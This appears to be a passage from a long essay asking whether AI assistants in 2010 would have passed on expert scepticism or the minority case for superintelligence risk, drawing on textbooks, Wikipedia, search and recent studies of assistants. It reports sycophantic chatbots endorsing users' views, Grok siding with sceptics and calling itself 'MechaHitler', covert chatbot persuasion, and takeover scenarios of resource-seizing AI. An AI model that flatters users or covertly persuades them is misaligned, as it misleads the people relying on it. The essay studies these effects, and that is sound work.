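The institute's proposed remedy was "Friendly AI", an AI with benevolent motives that stay stable while it improves itself. The AI's designers couldn't only give it a list of rules, because human values are extremely complicated and change over time. An AI with the official morality of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. The institute thought it might be better for the AI to learn values by observing people and asking them questions. It also argued that a restrictive global treaty on AI would be hard to enforce,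 though its successor, MIRI, has since changed its position on this considerably.

A newcomer could have read objections from someone who took the subject seriously. In October 2010 the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) restated what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that an advanced AGI built without a provably friendly design would probably improve very quickly and would probably end up with a mind too different from ours to keep humans around. Goertzel agreed that the argument made sense if you accepted its premises, but he didn't. A few months later, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen split Vinge's scenario into three claims: that we will build computers of at least human intelligence, perhaps within 100 years, that they will rapidly make themselves far more intelligent, and that this will transform the world beyond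 recognition. A reader could then doubt one claim without rejecting the others.

Most of the main texts had academic publishers:

| Text | Where it appeared | Kind of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | *Advances in Computers*, Academic Press | Academic book series |
| Vinge, 1993 | NASA-sponsored symposium, then *Whole Earth Review* | Conference paper and magazine article |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Volume from a systems research institute in Ontario | Academic, but obscure |
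| Omohundro, 2008 | Proceedings of the first AGI conference, IOS Press | Academic conference paper |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Oxford University Press | Academic book chapter |
| Chalmers, 2010 | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Academic journal article |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | Singularity Institute | The institute's own publication |

The table makes the minority's work look slightly better vetted than it was. The people at the first AGI conference already believed in AGI, and a chapter in an edited book doesn't have to convince a hostile reviewer. The table also leaves out most of what the minority wrote, which was on blogs. This includes Yudkowsky's long series of posts, his 2008 debate with Hanson about how fast an intelligence explosion would be, and most of the replies to objections. But an assistant that strongly preferred academic sources could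 still have found the main steps of the argument.

### In the textbooks

The case had also appeared in the textbook from which most students learned AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), 1,200 universities used it. Its third edition came out in December 2009, about four months after the AAAI report. Neither Russell nor Norvig had been on the panel.

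The new edition has a section on the ethics and risks of AI, with six risks. Five of them, including unemployment and the loss of people's sense of being unique, get a paragraph or two each. The sixth is that the success of AI might mean the end of the human race, and it gets three and a half pages. Russell and Norvig ask whether an AI system is riskier than ordinary software and give three reasons why it might be:

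- The system may be wrong about the state of the world. A missile defence system could detect an attack that isn't happening and launch a counterattack that kills billions.
- The designers may specify the wrong goal. People manage to suffer even in paradise, so a system that has to minimise human suffering might conclude that it should end the human race as soon as possible.
- The system may learn its way into behaviour that nobody intended. Russell and Norvig call this the most serious scenario and the only one unique to AI.

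Russell and Norvig quote Good on the intelligence explosion and cite Yudkowsky's chapter and Omohundro's paper. They also recall a suggestion by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that a program working on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers for the job. They conclude that even a chess program needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself.

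This outlines most of the minority case. Russell and Norvig don't estimate how likely any of it is, and they may not have agreed with Yudkowsky about the solution. They present friendliness as a problem of designing checks and balances for an evolving AI. In the comments on a LessWrong post, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, one reader thought Russell and Norvig had either misunderstood Yudkowsky's chapter or quietly disagreed with it. Another called the textbook's coverage the biggest boost to Friendly AI's legitimacy they could think of.

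Russell (2019) recalls in *Human Compatible* that the textbook's first edition, in 1995, ended with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?", which pointed to good and bad outcomes without reaching a firm conclusion. He writes that by 2010 the people who had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing were mostly outsiders to the field. That supports the usual picture of who was worried, but by then his own textbook included the outsiders' arguments.

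Other textbooks gave superintelligence less attention. In *Social and Ethical Consequences*, a section of their AI textbook, Poole and Mackworth (2010) acknowledge that autonomous agents could take "unanticipated actions beyond our control". But they spend most of the section on driverless cars, robot companions and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They mention Bill Joy's unsuccessful call for a moratorium and describe robot rebellion as a fear in our collective subconscious. They don't mention the intelligence explosion, although Alan Mackworth had been on the AAAI panel and so must have known of the idea.

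Few casual newcomers would have reached chapter 26 of a technical textbook that cost $109 in hardcover. An assistant trained on books could have drawn on that chapter for free for anyone who asked. The replay might therefore have given newcomers more of the minority case than the real 2010 did, if the assistant brought it up.

### Wikipedia, search engines and the press

Even with open access in 2010, whether curious people found the minority's best work depended on what others chose to link, print or leave out. The fair comparison for AI assistants is therefore with that filtered web.

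The obvious place to start was Wikipedia's article on the singularity. It changed often, so a copy from January 2013, *Technological singularity*, is only a rough guide to the 2010 version. According to the copy's section on basic concepts, it was unclear whether an intelligence explosion would be good, bad or an existential threat, because most AGI researchers had not dealt with the issue. The section then named the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute as places that worked on it. The next paragraph named prominent doubters, including Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. Further down, the article explained that an AI might cause human extinction without any ill will toward people, by taking the resources they live on.

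A reader of the 2013 version of the Wikipedia article would have found the scepticism, the main argument for worry and the names of the organisations to look up, but it is uncertain how much of this was there in 2010. By early 2011 the article probably had at least one flaw. It quoted Good's line about the last invention people would ever need, but left out his condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. Without that condition, Good's warning reads more like a promise. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the textbook noticed that Wikipedia had omitted it, and it was still missing in the 2013 copy. The Singularity Institute's website for its annual conference left it out too.

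Wikipedia had a separate article, *Friendly artificial intelligence*. Its text dates from late 2014 or after, but two of its references are marked as retrieved on 20 August 2010. One is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if we knew more and thought faster, and the other is the institute's list of its research areas. So by the summer of 2010 the article very likely linked to the minority's own work.

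Wikipedia's rules help to explain this arrangement. CAPipedia, the internal wiki of the Civil Air Patrol, has an undated copy of Wikipedia's fringe theories guideline. Under that guideline, an article on a mainstream subject should not give undue weight to an idea that scholars in the field don't broadly support. Longer treatment belongs in an article about the idea itself, which must also make clear how the idea relates to the majority view. Under a rule like this, the general article on AI could have had almost nothing on machine superintelligence while another page, one link away, laid out the case at length. The rule limits how many people come across a fringe idea by accident, but people who look for the idea can still find plenty about it.

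In 2010 Google ranked pages partly by how many other pages linked to them, and since December 2009 it had adjusted results to users' past searches even when they weren't signed in. Much depended on the words people chose. Searching for "singularity" would have turned up a great deal, much of it about the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book predicted a mostly wonderful future, but a plain question about dangerous machines might have led to pages about film robots instead. Even experienced readers had trouble. The LessWrong user who started the January 2011 discussion half-remembered the AAAI report and needed other people's help to identify it, because searching from a vague description didn't work. A modern assistant would have been far better at that task than the search engines of the time.

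Newspapers and magazines covered the subject, often with more drama than the researchers liked. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* links to a July 2009 *New York Times* article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which is close to the opposite of what the panel concluded. The article included both sides. In a passage reprinted in *Commonweal*, it traced the idea from Good to Vinge and noted that some scientists found it plausible and unnerving. It also quoted Horvitz, who compared some technologists' enthusiasm to belief in the Rapture. In early 2011, *Time* told readers to suppress the "intellectual gag reflex" they would feel at the idea of superintelligent immortal cyborgs, because the idea was worth evaluating carefully.

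Articles like these made the subject sound exciting and slightly ridiculous. They also gave curious readers names to search for, though the pages those readers found weren't always impressive. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a LessWrong user complained that the Singularity Institute still linked to "Creating Friendly AI", a very long document about ten years old and full of dead links. Someone else replied that they had found the document a year or two earlier, while looking for something about the singularity to distract themselves from gloomy thoughts about the economy. It got them interested in Yudkowsky's writing, and through that in LessWrong.

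## How AI assistants answer questions on which most experts agree

By 2010 both the AAAI panel's scepticism and most of the case for worry were in print, so an assistant trained on the writing of the time could have drawn on both. According to the first premise, it would have given newcomers the scepticism and little else. Asking a current assistant is a poor test of this, because its training text includes writing about AI risk since 2010, and some developers of assistants are worried themselves. But researchers have studied how assistants answer other questions on which most experts agree. How well their findings apply to 2010 depends on how similar the question of machine superintelligence was to the ones they studied.

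### Why answers move toward the majority view

An AI assistant is more likely to give answers that appear often and in much the same form in its training text than answers that are rare or new. In *Consensus machines*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2025) calls the resulting spread of likely answers the model's "consensus", but he points out that it isn't a vote of experts. It depends on what people wrote, what later training favoured, and how the user worded the question.

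Counting texts and polling experts would probably give similar results on climate change, because climate scientists have written an enormous amount about it. The results might have differed for machine superintelligence in 2010. Most AI researchers who doubted it had written at most a sentence or two about it, and the people who wrote at length were mostly enthusiasts like Kurzweil, worriers like Yudkowsky, and novelists. A model that had only learned to predict text might therefore have continued the newcomer's question with an optimistic prediction or a description of a robot uprising instead of the panel's doubts.

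Post-training probably pushes answers more strongly toward the experts' view. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes how people rank between four and nine of a model's answers to each of many prompts. Developers then train a second model to predict the rankings, and adjust the original model until its answers score well. Hausfather thinks this tends to collapse many plausible replies into one "good, safe, helpful reply".

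An annotator in 2010 who knew nothing about AI would probably prefer an answer to the newcomer's question that cited a panel of prominent scientists over one that explained how a machine might destroy humanity while making paperclips. That preference would be sensible on most subjects. An assistant could learn it without anyone ranking answers about superintelligence. Models generalise from their training, so thousands of rankings on medicine, history and physics could teach an assistant to side with recognised experts on everything else.

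Some of this narrowing is desirable, since it makes answers more accurate and less toxic. But according to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), people who come to rely on assistants become less likely to encounter views outside the range that assistants usually give.

Web search can move an assistant's answer toward expert opinion or away from it. An assistant that found the AAAI report would have answered differently from one that found a newspaper article about worried scientists.

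Short answers also favor the majority view. "Leading researchers consider this unlikely" is a complete answer, and since Horvitz and Selman had given almost no reasons for the panel's view, a summary of it would have lost very little. The minority case needs several steps, and a one-sentence version, "some people worry that AI could destroy humanity", leaves out the reasons. The reader may not notice the omission. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of research on chatbots, that when people get a single polished answer, they rely on the machine to compare views and spot omissions.

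### The rules developers write

Annotators rely on written rules as well as their own taste. OpenAI publishes its rules for its models as the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Timoneda notes that whoever writes such rules has to decide which questions have a right answer and whose views should be considered. Probably no one writing rules in 2010 would have considered machine superintelligence specifically, so the general rules would have mattered most.

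OpenAI's rules mostly favour telling the newcomer about the minority case. The December 2025 version of the Model Spec, in force during Timoneda's study, included the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". When it announced an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", provided the model wasn't causing significant harm.

The current Model Spec dates from October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to "exercise good judgment" where their instructions run out. Two of its five values, honesty and human agency, bear on the newcomer's question. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand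 and choose for themselves. An assistant that followed both would have to admit that the experts' forecast was uncertain. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the old and new texts "philosophically and practically similar", so the revision probably doesn't change much here.

Companies also have a reason to prefer cautious answers. One of the stated goals in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* was to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the preamble, which sets out the company's goals, isn't a direct instruction to the model. But people with that goal wrote the instructions. In 2010, a company would probably have had to justify itself more if its product had warned schoolchildren about the end of the world than if it had quoted AAAI.

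Anthropic tests its models for even-handedness by asking them to argue opposing positions on paired political prompts. A test like that wouldn't have included a newcomer's question about AI risk, because the topic had no political sides in 2010. An assistant could have passed the test and still dismissed the minority view in one line.

### How assistants handle settled and disputed questions

Written rules don't fully determine how an assistant behaves, so Timoneda ran an experiment with 7,500 scripted conversations on six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In most conversations, an invented user revealed a view on a topic through small talk, then asked a question about it and pressed twice for a direct answer. In others, the user asked the question without any small talk first. The topics were climate change, Nazism, abortion, Catalan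 independence, and whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

Two of the models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, classified every answer. They first labeled it as taking a position or not, then placed it on a scale from 0 to 10. An answer that described both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal. The two models agreed in 93.9% of cases. A human coder checked 700 of the classifications and agreed with them fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74.

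On climate change, a score of 10 meant the scientific consensus that people are causing global warming and that it is serious. The scores in the table exclude refusals.

| System | Climate score with strong sceptics | Climate score with strong believers | Share of abortion answers that took no position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.82 | 9.94 | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.97 | 10.00 | 76% |
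| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9.97 | 10.00 | 78% |
| Gemma 4 | 9.47 | 10.00 | 100% |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.78 | 8.35 | 85% |

Four of the systems gave sceptics and believers practically the same answer about the climate. Gemma avoided taking a position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. Grok scored 9.64 when the user had revealed nothing, but its score was far from that for sceptics, and it took their side outright in about a quarter of its answers to them.

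All six systems moved slightly closer to the consensus each time users pressed for a direct answer, and Grok moved the most, by 0.85 of a point. This is only partly relevant to the persistent newcomer, because Timoneda's users just demanded a straight answer and didn't ask who disagreed or what the dissenters' best argument was. A commenter on the blog Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media* (2026) tried something closer to that with climate scepticism and found that assistants will give minority views, "but you have to ask specifically".

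Premise 1 would be well supported if assistants in 2010 had treated the newcomer's question as they now treat climate change, but Timoneda's explanation for the firm answers makes it uncertain that they would have. A company takes little risk by stating a position backed by strong evidence or a widely shared norm. On a disputed political subject, people can quote almost any clear answer as the company's own partisan view, so many systems decline to give one. When nothing is at stake, a system can safely agree with the user, as all six did about pizza.

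Machine superintelligence in 2010 doesn't fit any of these categories well. Experts had issued an official-looking statement about it, as they have about climate change, but nobody had comparable evidence. The climate consensus rests on basic physics, more than a century of temperature records, ice cores, satellites and thousands of published studies that other scientists have tried to find fault with. The AAAI panel's report was a forecast, based on a few months of discussion, about a technology that nobody knew how to build. An assistant that could tell strong evidence from weak should have been much less firm about superintelligence than about the climate, but one that mainly recognised the form of an expert statement might have been equally firm about both.

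A newcomer who distrusted the first answer could have tried a second assistant, but might have learned little from it. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), researchers asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main clusters, the larger around time as a river and the smaller around time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) re-examines that work and finds that much of the measured similarity comes from the answers sharing a language, topic, length and chatty style. The convergence is real but smaller than it first seemed. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that eight models differed from one another less than people do on an 18-item questionnaire about their view of the world. But the abortion column in the table shows that the choice of assistant can matter a great deal on a question with no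 agreed answer.

### Making experts look more alike than they are

Even if the assistant does report what AI researchers think, it may exaggerate how much they agree. The best evidence comes from philosophy, where a large survey records individual philosophers' views. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) used the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialisms and where they got their doctorates, and asked seven models to answer 100 survey questions as each philosopher would. They then compared the models' answers with the philosophers' own.

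The real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models' imitations of them. On ten of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher it imitated. The models also relied heavily on stereotypes. In the full survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the models' answers, the gap was about 69 points.

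An assistant that exaggerates group differences could easily have misrepresented AI researchers too. It would have described McAllester and Horvitz as typical sceptical panelists, although their own views were less dismissive than the panel's report. It might also have made everyone at the Singularity Institute sound like Yudkowsky at his most extreme.

The comparison is imperfect because an assistant might be better at describing a field than at imitating individuals in it. Shi and Haupt also used a setting that removes randomness from the models' answers, which may have reduced the variation. The real philosophers skipped about four fifths of the questions, and people who answer only when they have a view may disagree more than those who answer everything. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) had models impersonate more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science, and were more optimistic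 about how closely models can reproduce a population's views.

### When the assistant agrees with the user instead

Post-training can also make a model's answers differ from the experts'. Annotators tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models learn to agree with users. This causes much of their sycophancy. According to research that Ghosh and colleagues review, sycophantic chatbots endorse users' beliefs and opinions almost 50% more than other people do when judging the same situation. Users also trust these chatbots more and rate them higher, so companies have little commercial reason to make them less sycophantic.

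Timoneda found that much of the assistants' agreement with users comes before any direct question. In the abortion conversations, the invented users first made four statements about their views. By the fourth, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal users, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). When then asked directly, DeepSeek declined to take a position in about three quarters of its answers, so someone who studied only those answers would have thought it was reticent.

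Assistants could have been more sycophantic about the newcomer's question on AI risk than they are about climate change, because few people in 2010 would have complained if an assistant had humoured a worried user or joked with an amused one. In that respect, the question was more like one about pizza.

Sycophancy would not necessarily have helped the minority case, even among the people who mattered most, those who already leaned toward it. An assistant can agree warmly with someone without giving them a good argument, so a person who feared robots like those in films might only have had that fear slightly strengthened. Curious people also have many odd ideas. If an assistant encourages someone's interest in perpetual motion, cold fusion and machine superintelligence equally, its encouragement gives them no reason to spend the next ten years on superintelligence.

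### Should anyone want assistants to follow the experts?

Hausfather is cautiously hopeful about AI assistants' tendency to favor expert opinion. A Google search on the climate usually lists reputable sources such as NASA first, but people who scroll down can soon find a blog that confirms what they already think. An assistant tries to give the single best answer, so expert views could reach many more people. Hausfather mainly fears that assistants will split along ideological lines, with people choosing the one that suits them.

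The philosopher Dan Williams made a related argument in his March 2026 essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion". He thinks that assistants are now moving public opinion back toward experts, and he introduced the word "technocratising" for this effect. The news site Hvylya quotes him as saying that social media had helped populists by "exposing voters to widespread non-elite perspectives" and by making it easier to organise around them. The early LessWrong, though hardly a populist movement, benefited from the same openness, since people with no academic standing could publish long arguments and find readers who would organise around them.

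Robin Hanson is much less happy about the pull toward consensus. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compared AI models under pressure to conform to elite consensus with Winston, the hero of George Orwell's *1984*, whom the state breaks so thoroughly that he sincerely accepts that 2+2=5. One reader replied that Hanson was assuming elite beliefs are currently incoherent and conflict with strong evidence. Another asked for an example of a taboo as illogical as 2+2=5.

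A third commenter thought the pressure on models to conform was "modest, and declining". The commenter said early models had deferred to mainstream medical opinion, but recent ones were more open to practitioners outside it, and any bias related to status was now hard to detect. The commenter also thought companies had a good incentive to avoid such bias, because making a model stupid about one subject makes it worse at others the company cares about. That is one person's impression, but an episode Hausfather describes gives some support to the idea that a small change to one kind of answer can affect others. In 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok was soon making antisemitic insinuations and calling itself "MechaHitler", which xAI presumably hadn't wanted.

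Another commenter thought "elite consensus" was a polite name for a company protecting its brand and avoiding liability. This fits OpenAI's stated goal of avoiding reputational harm, and it suggests a different forecast for unfashionable ideas. If companies mostly want to avoid embarrassment, their models' answers may become more open to alternative medicine, which has millions of respectable users, but stay dismissive of ideas that sound absurd, as machine superintelligence did to many people in 2010.

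Hausfather and Hanson may disagree more about experts than about assistants. Hausfather's examples are subjects like climate change and vaccines, where experts have earned their authority by testing their claims. Hanson is thinking of cases where authorities have weaker grounds. The AAAI panel was somewhere in between, because its members knew more than almost anyone about how AI systems worked in 2009 but had no special record of predicting what such systems would do decades later.

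### Three answers the newcomer might have got

These are constructed examples of short answers to "Could machines become smarter than us, and would that be dangerous?", using only facts and arguments that were available in 2010. An assistant that defers to expert bodies might have given this one:

> Machines already outperform people at some narrow tasks, such as chess, but none has anything like general human intelligence, and progress has been slower than early researchers hoped. In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers considered whether machines might rapidly improve themselves and escape human control, and thought such outcomes unlikely. It suggested that the public pays too much attention to these scenarios and too little to more ordinary problems.

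An assistant that reports both sides and how much support each has might have answered:

> Possibly, but experts disagree about whether and when it will happen. In a 2006 conference poll, 41% said machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said machines would never do so. Most leading researchers who have commented doubt that machine intelligence will suddenly surpass ours. A minority, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that a superintelligent machine could be catastrophic without being hostile, because it might pursue a goal that conflicts with human survival. A leading AI textbook discusses this risk, but few researchers have studied it.

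An assistant that assesses the arguments for itself might have gone further:

> Probably yes, eventually. Brains are physical systems, and there is no good reason to think human intelligence is the highest possible. The danger would come from the machine's goals. A machine could achieve almost any goal more easily if it had more resources and nobody switched it off, and nobody knows how to specify a goal that covers everything people care about. The argument is weakest on how fast this would happen, because gradual progress might leave time to correct mistakes. A 2009 panel of experts thought the extreme outcomes unlikely, but it published almost no reasons, so its opinion shouldn't settle the question.

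Premise 1 predicts the first answer. The climate results make that prediction plausible, since most of the systems in Timoneda's experiment gave the experts' view and kept to it. A fact-checker would have found little to correct in the answer, even though it leaves out the panel's request for more research and the whole argument for worry.

The second answer seems the most likely from an assistant that behaves like current ones. When Timoneda's users asked about abortion without revealing a view, five of the six systems took no side in at least 98% of their answers, and describing both sides is a common way to do that. OpenAI's rules on agendas and uncertainty also make the second answer more likely. In about 35 words, the newcomer would have learned two names to look up and one reason for worry. Premise 1 would then be only partly true, and much would depend on whether the newcomer followed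 up on the names. But if the assistant had made researchers look as uniform as Shi and Haupt's imitation philosophers, "most leading researchers" might have become "researchers", which would have made the second answer close to the first.

There is less evidence for the third answer, but it isn't far-fetched. GPT-5.5 took a position on abortion in nearly every answer to users who had revealed no view, OpenAI now wants its models to use judgment, and the commenter on Hanson's post thought that deference was fading. But an assistant that uses its own judgment won't necessarily side with the minority. It could have judged Goertzel's objections more convincing, or concluded that a danger several decades away didn't deserve attention yet. The third answer is also the easiest to make unrealistically good, because anyone writing it today knows which arguments people later took seriously.

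## Whether the newcomer would have reached the minority's own writing

If an assistant mentions Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the newcomer has two names to look up. According to the second premise, most newcomers would have stopped at the assistant's answer and never read the minority's own writing. Researchers have measured which pages current systems cite and how often people visit those pages, though mostly with everyday questions. Much of this work concerns Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that have appeared above many search results since 2024.

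### Which pages an assistant cites

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, took 11,000 queries that people had once typed into Google and ran them through several search systems. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini with web search, for AI Overviews and for Google's ordinary results:

| | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of sources | 3 | 7 | 9 to 10 |
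| Encyclopedias and reference sites | 27.3% | about 10% | about 10% |
| News sites | 7.2% | about 2% | about 2% |
| Social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 13.4% |

GPT-4o-mini cited Wikipedia in nearly half of its answers and hardly ever cited a forum. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in other models. On questions about consumer electronics, user-written sites made up 34% of Google's results but only 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. The AI systems also cited newer pages than Google did. Newer pages make sense for questions about phones, but an assistant that also cited them on other subjects might have chosen a recent newspaper article over Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson.

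A cited page may also contribute little to the answer. Huang and colleagues split a sample of answers into single factual statements and used another model to judge how well each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, forum and social media pages scored about 22 percentage points below the average cited page, and Wikipedia scored about 5 points above it. Pages with a negative tone scored about 14 points below average, and an essay on human extinction would presumably count as negative. Long pages scored well, which would have helped Yudkowsky, but much of their advantage came from the scoring method, because a long page has more passages that might match a statement. Forum pages are often short, so the same flaw may have exaggerated their gap.

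These results make AI search look narrower than ordinary search, but *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) seems to suggest the opposite. It found that, on average, 53% of the sites behind an AI Overview were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% were missing even from the top hundred. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covered 55,393 trending searches and found that about 30% of the cited sites were absent from the first page of results. The cited sites also had higher credibility scores than the results on that page.

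Both findings can be true because a site's rank doesn't determine its type. If an AI Overview left out a Reddit thread ranked second and cited a university lecture ranked 120th, it would be citing a much lower-ranked page and also replacing a user-written page with a more respectable one.

The deeper reach would have helped a blog like Overcoming Bias. If one of its posts had ranked 60th for the newcomer's question in 2010, practically nobody searching on Google would have scrolled far enough to see it, but an assistant could have cited it. The preference for respectable sites might have hurt the blog, though perhaps not much. More than half of GPT-4o-mini's citations went to sites other than encyclopedias, news outlets, government bodies and social media, so there was room for a blog by an economics professor. The preference might have hurt LessWrong more, because its members posted and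 argued with each other, much as they would on a forum. The most likely citation was Wikipedia, whose article on the singularity named the Singularity Institute by 2013. A newcomer could have reached the minority that way, but only by opening the article and then clicking again.

The assistant might also have treated the newcomer's question as general knowledge and answered without searching, which would have left it with no links to cite. When Kirsten and colleagues let GPT-4o decide whether to search, it usually didn't, and on questions about AI topics such as machine translation it almost never did. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer assistants may search more readily.

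Ten links also show disagreement that a single answer can hide. Kirsten and colleagues collected 209 yes-or-no questions that a model could not easily answer. All of Google's top results leaned the same way on only 16% of them, whereas the AI systems gave a plain yes or no 74% of the time. When the researchers repeated the questions five minutes later, with randomness set as low as each system allowed, the systems changed their verdicts on 9% to 27% of them. So among thousands of newcomers, some might have got a much more worrying answer than others by chance.

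### How often people click through

Questions like the newcomer's often trigger AI summaries. Xu and colleagues found one for 65% of searches phrased as questions, compared with about 10% of other searches.

In March 2025, 900 American adults let the Pew Research Center record their browsing (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*). They clicked on a search result in 15% of their visits to results pages without an AI summary, but in only 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with a summary (26%) than after a page without one (16%).

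PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* reports that Google objected to the study's "flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The study does have weaknesses. The researchers collected the results pages in April to see which searches produced summaries, so the data may count some participants as having seen a summary when they hadn't. Questions with short answers may also be more likely to produce summaries and need fewer clicks regardless. Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the length and form of each query and still found a gap in clicks, but they don't claim that the summaries caused it.

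A later experiment makes a causal effect much more plausible. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people to install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension silently removed AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group and moved the other results up. On searches that would have produced an overview, people who saw it made an average of 0.38 clicks on ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. They clicked on no ordinary results in 72% of these searches, compared with 54% for the group without overviews. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their searches, so those who clicked less apparently didn't feel they were missing anything.

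Even without the summaries, 54% of these searches led to no outside page, which matters when comparing the replay with the real 2010. Open access let people read the minority's pages, but most people who searched for something related probably didn't.

The effect of AI summaries on traffic to particular sites can be small. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared search traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in German and French, before and after AI Overviews reached all American users. The English articles lost about 5% of their search traffic. Only about 40% of their readers were in the United States, and many searches still had no overview, so the loss among people who saw one was probably larger.

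In one test, AI answers led people to a wider range of material. In late 2024, *The Washington Post* tested a search tool on 37,561 readers, some of whom got an AI answer with links to up to five articles above the usual results. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, found that readers with AI answers clicked less on the usual results, but they often clicked on the cited articles and searched 29% more. They opened 6% more articles overall and read more about less popular topics. But these readers had already chosen to search the newspaper's website, and every link led to another *Post* article. Even articles on obscure topics had the backing of the *Post*'s editors, which writing on LessWrong lacked.

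None of these studies gives a figure for the replay, where the device replaces the results page altogether. The closest comparison is with links inside AI answers. Agarwal and Sen reported in a later summary of their experiment that these links accounted for about 8% of all clicks at Google. *Post* readers, however, followed them after roughly one search in seven. A newcomer curious enough to ask about superintelligence might have behaved more like a *Post* reader than like someone looking up a recipe. Even so, most newcomers would probably not have clicked, so this part of premise 2 seems fairly well supported.

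### Whether the answer would have changed their minds

A newcomer might also have stopped because the answer was persuasive. The best-known evidence that AI conversations can change firm beliefs is a 2024 study in which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, responding to each person's evidence, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later.

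In nine later trials, AI dialogues also reduced conspiracy beliefs substantially, by an average of 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites this figure.

An assistant in 2010 might have talked people out of worrying about superintelligence in the same way, but it would have had fewer arguments to use. GPT-4 Turbo had instructions to persuade and could draw on years of detailed rebuttals of popular conspiracy theories. The 2010 assistant would have had a panel's opinion, published with almost no reasons, and a few thoughtful objections from people like Goertzel. Most newcomers also didn't have a firm belief for it to overturn.

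Assistants can change opinions without trying to persuade. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx's *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports an experiment with 4,088 Americans and 65 policy proposals. Most participants discussed a set of proposals with one of six models, which were not told to argue for either side, and the rest talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said their views had changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on questions about American politics and 1.30 on questions about how chatbots should behave. Some of that movement would have happened anyway, because people don't answer a question identically twice.

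The opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issues. If the same were true of superintelligence, an assistant with no agenda would have shifted newcomers' opinions in roughly the same way as a well-run public discussion. But nobody held such a discussion in 2010, and it isn't obvious which side would have gained.

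Velez and colleagues tested something closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot, let 3,160 registered voters get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided them into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, but one of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view.

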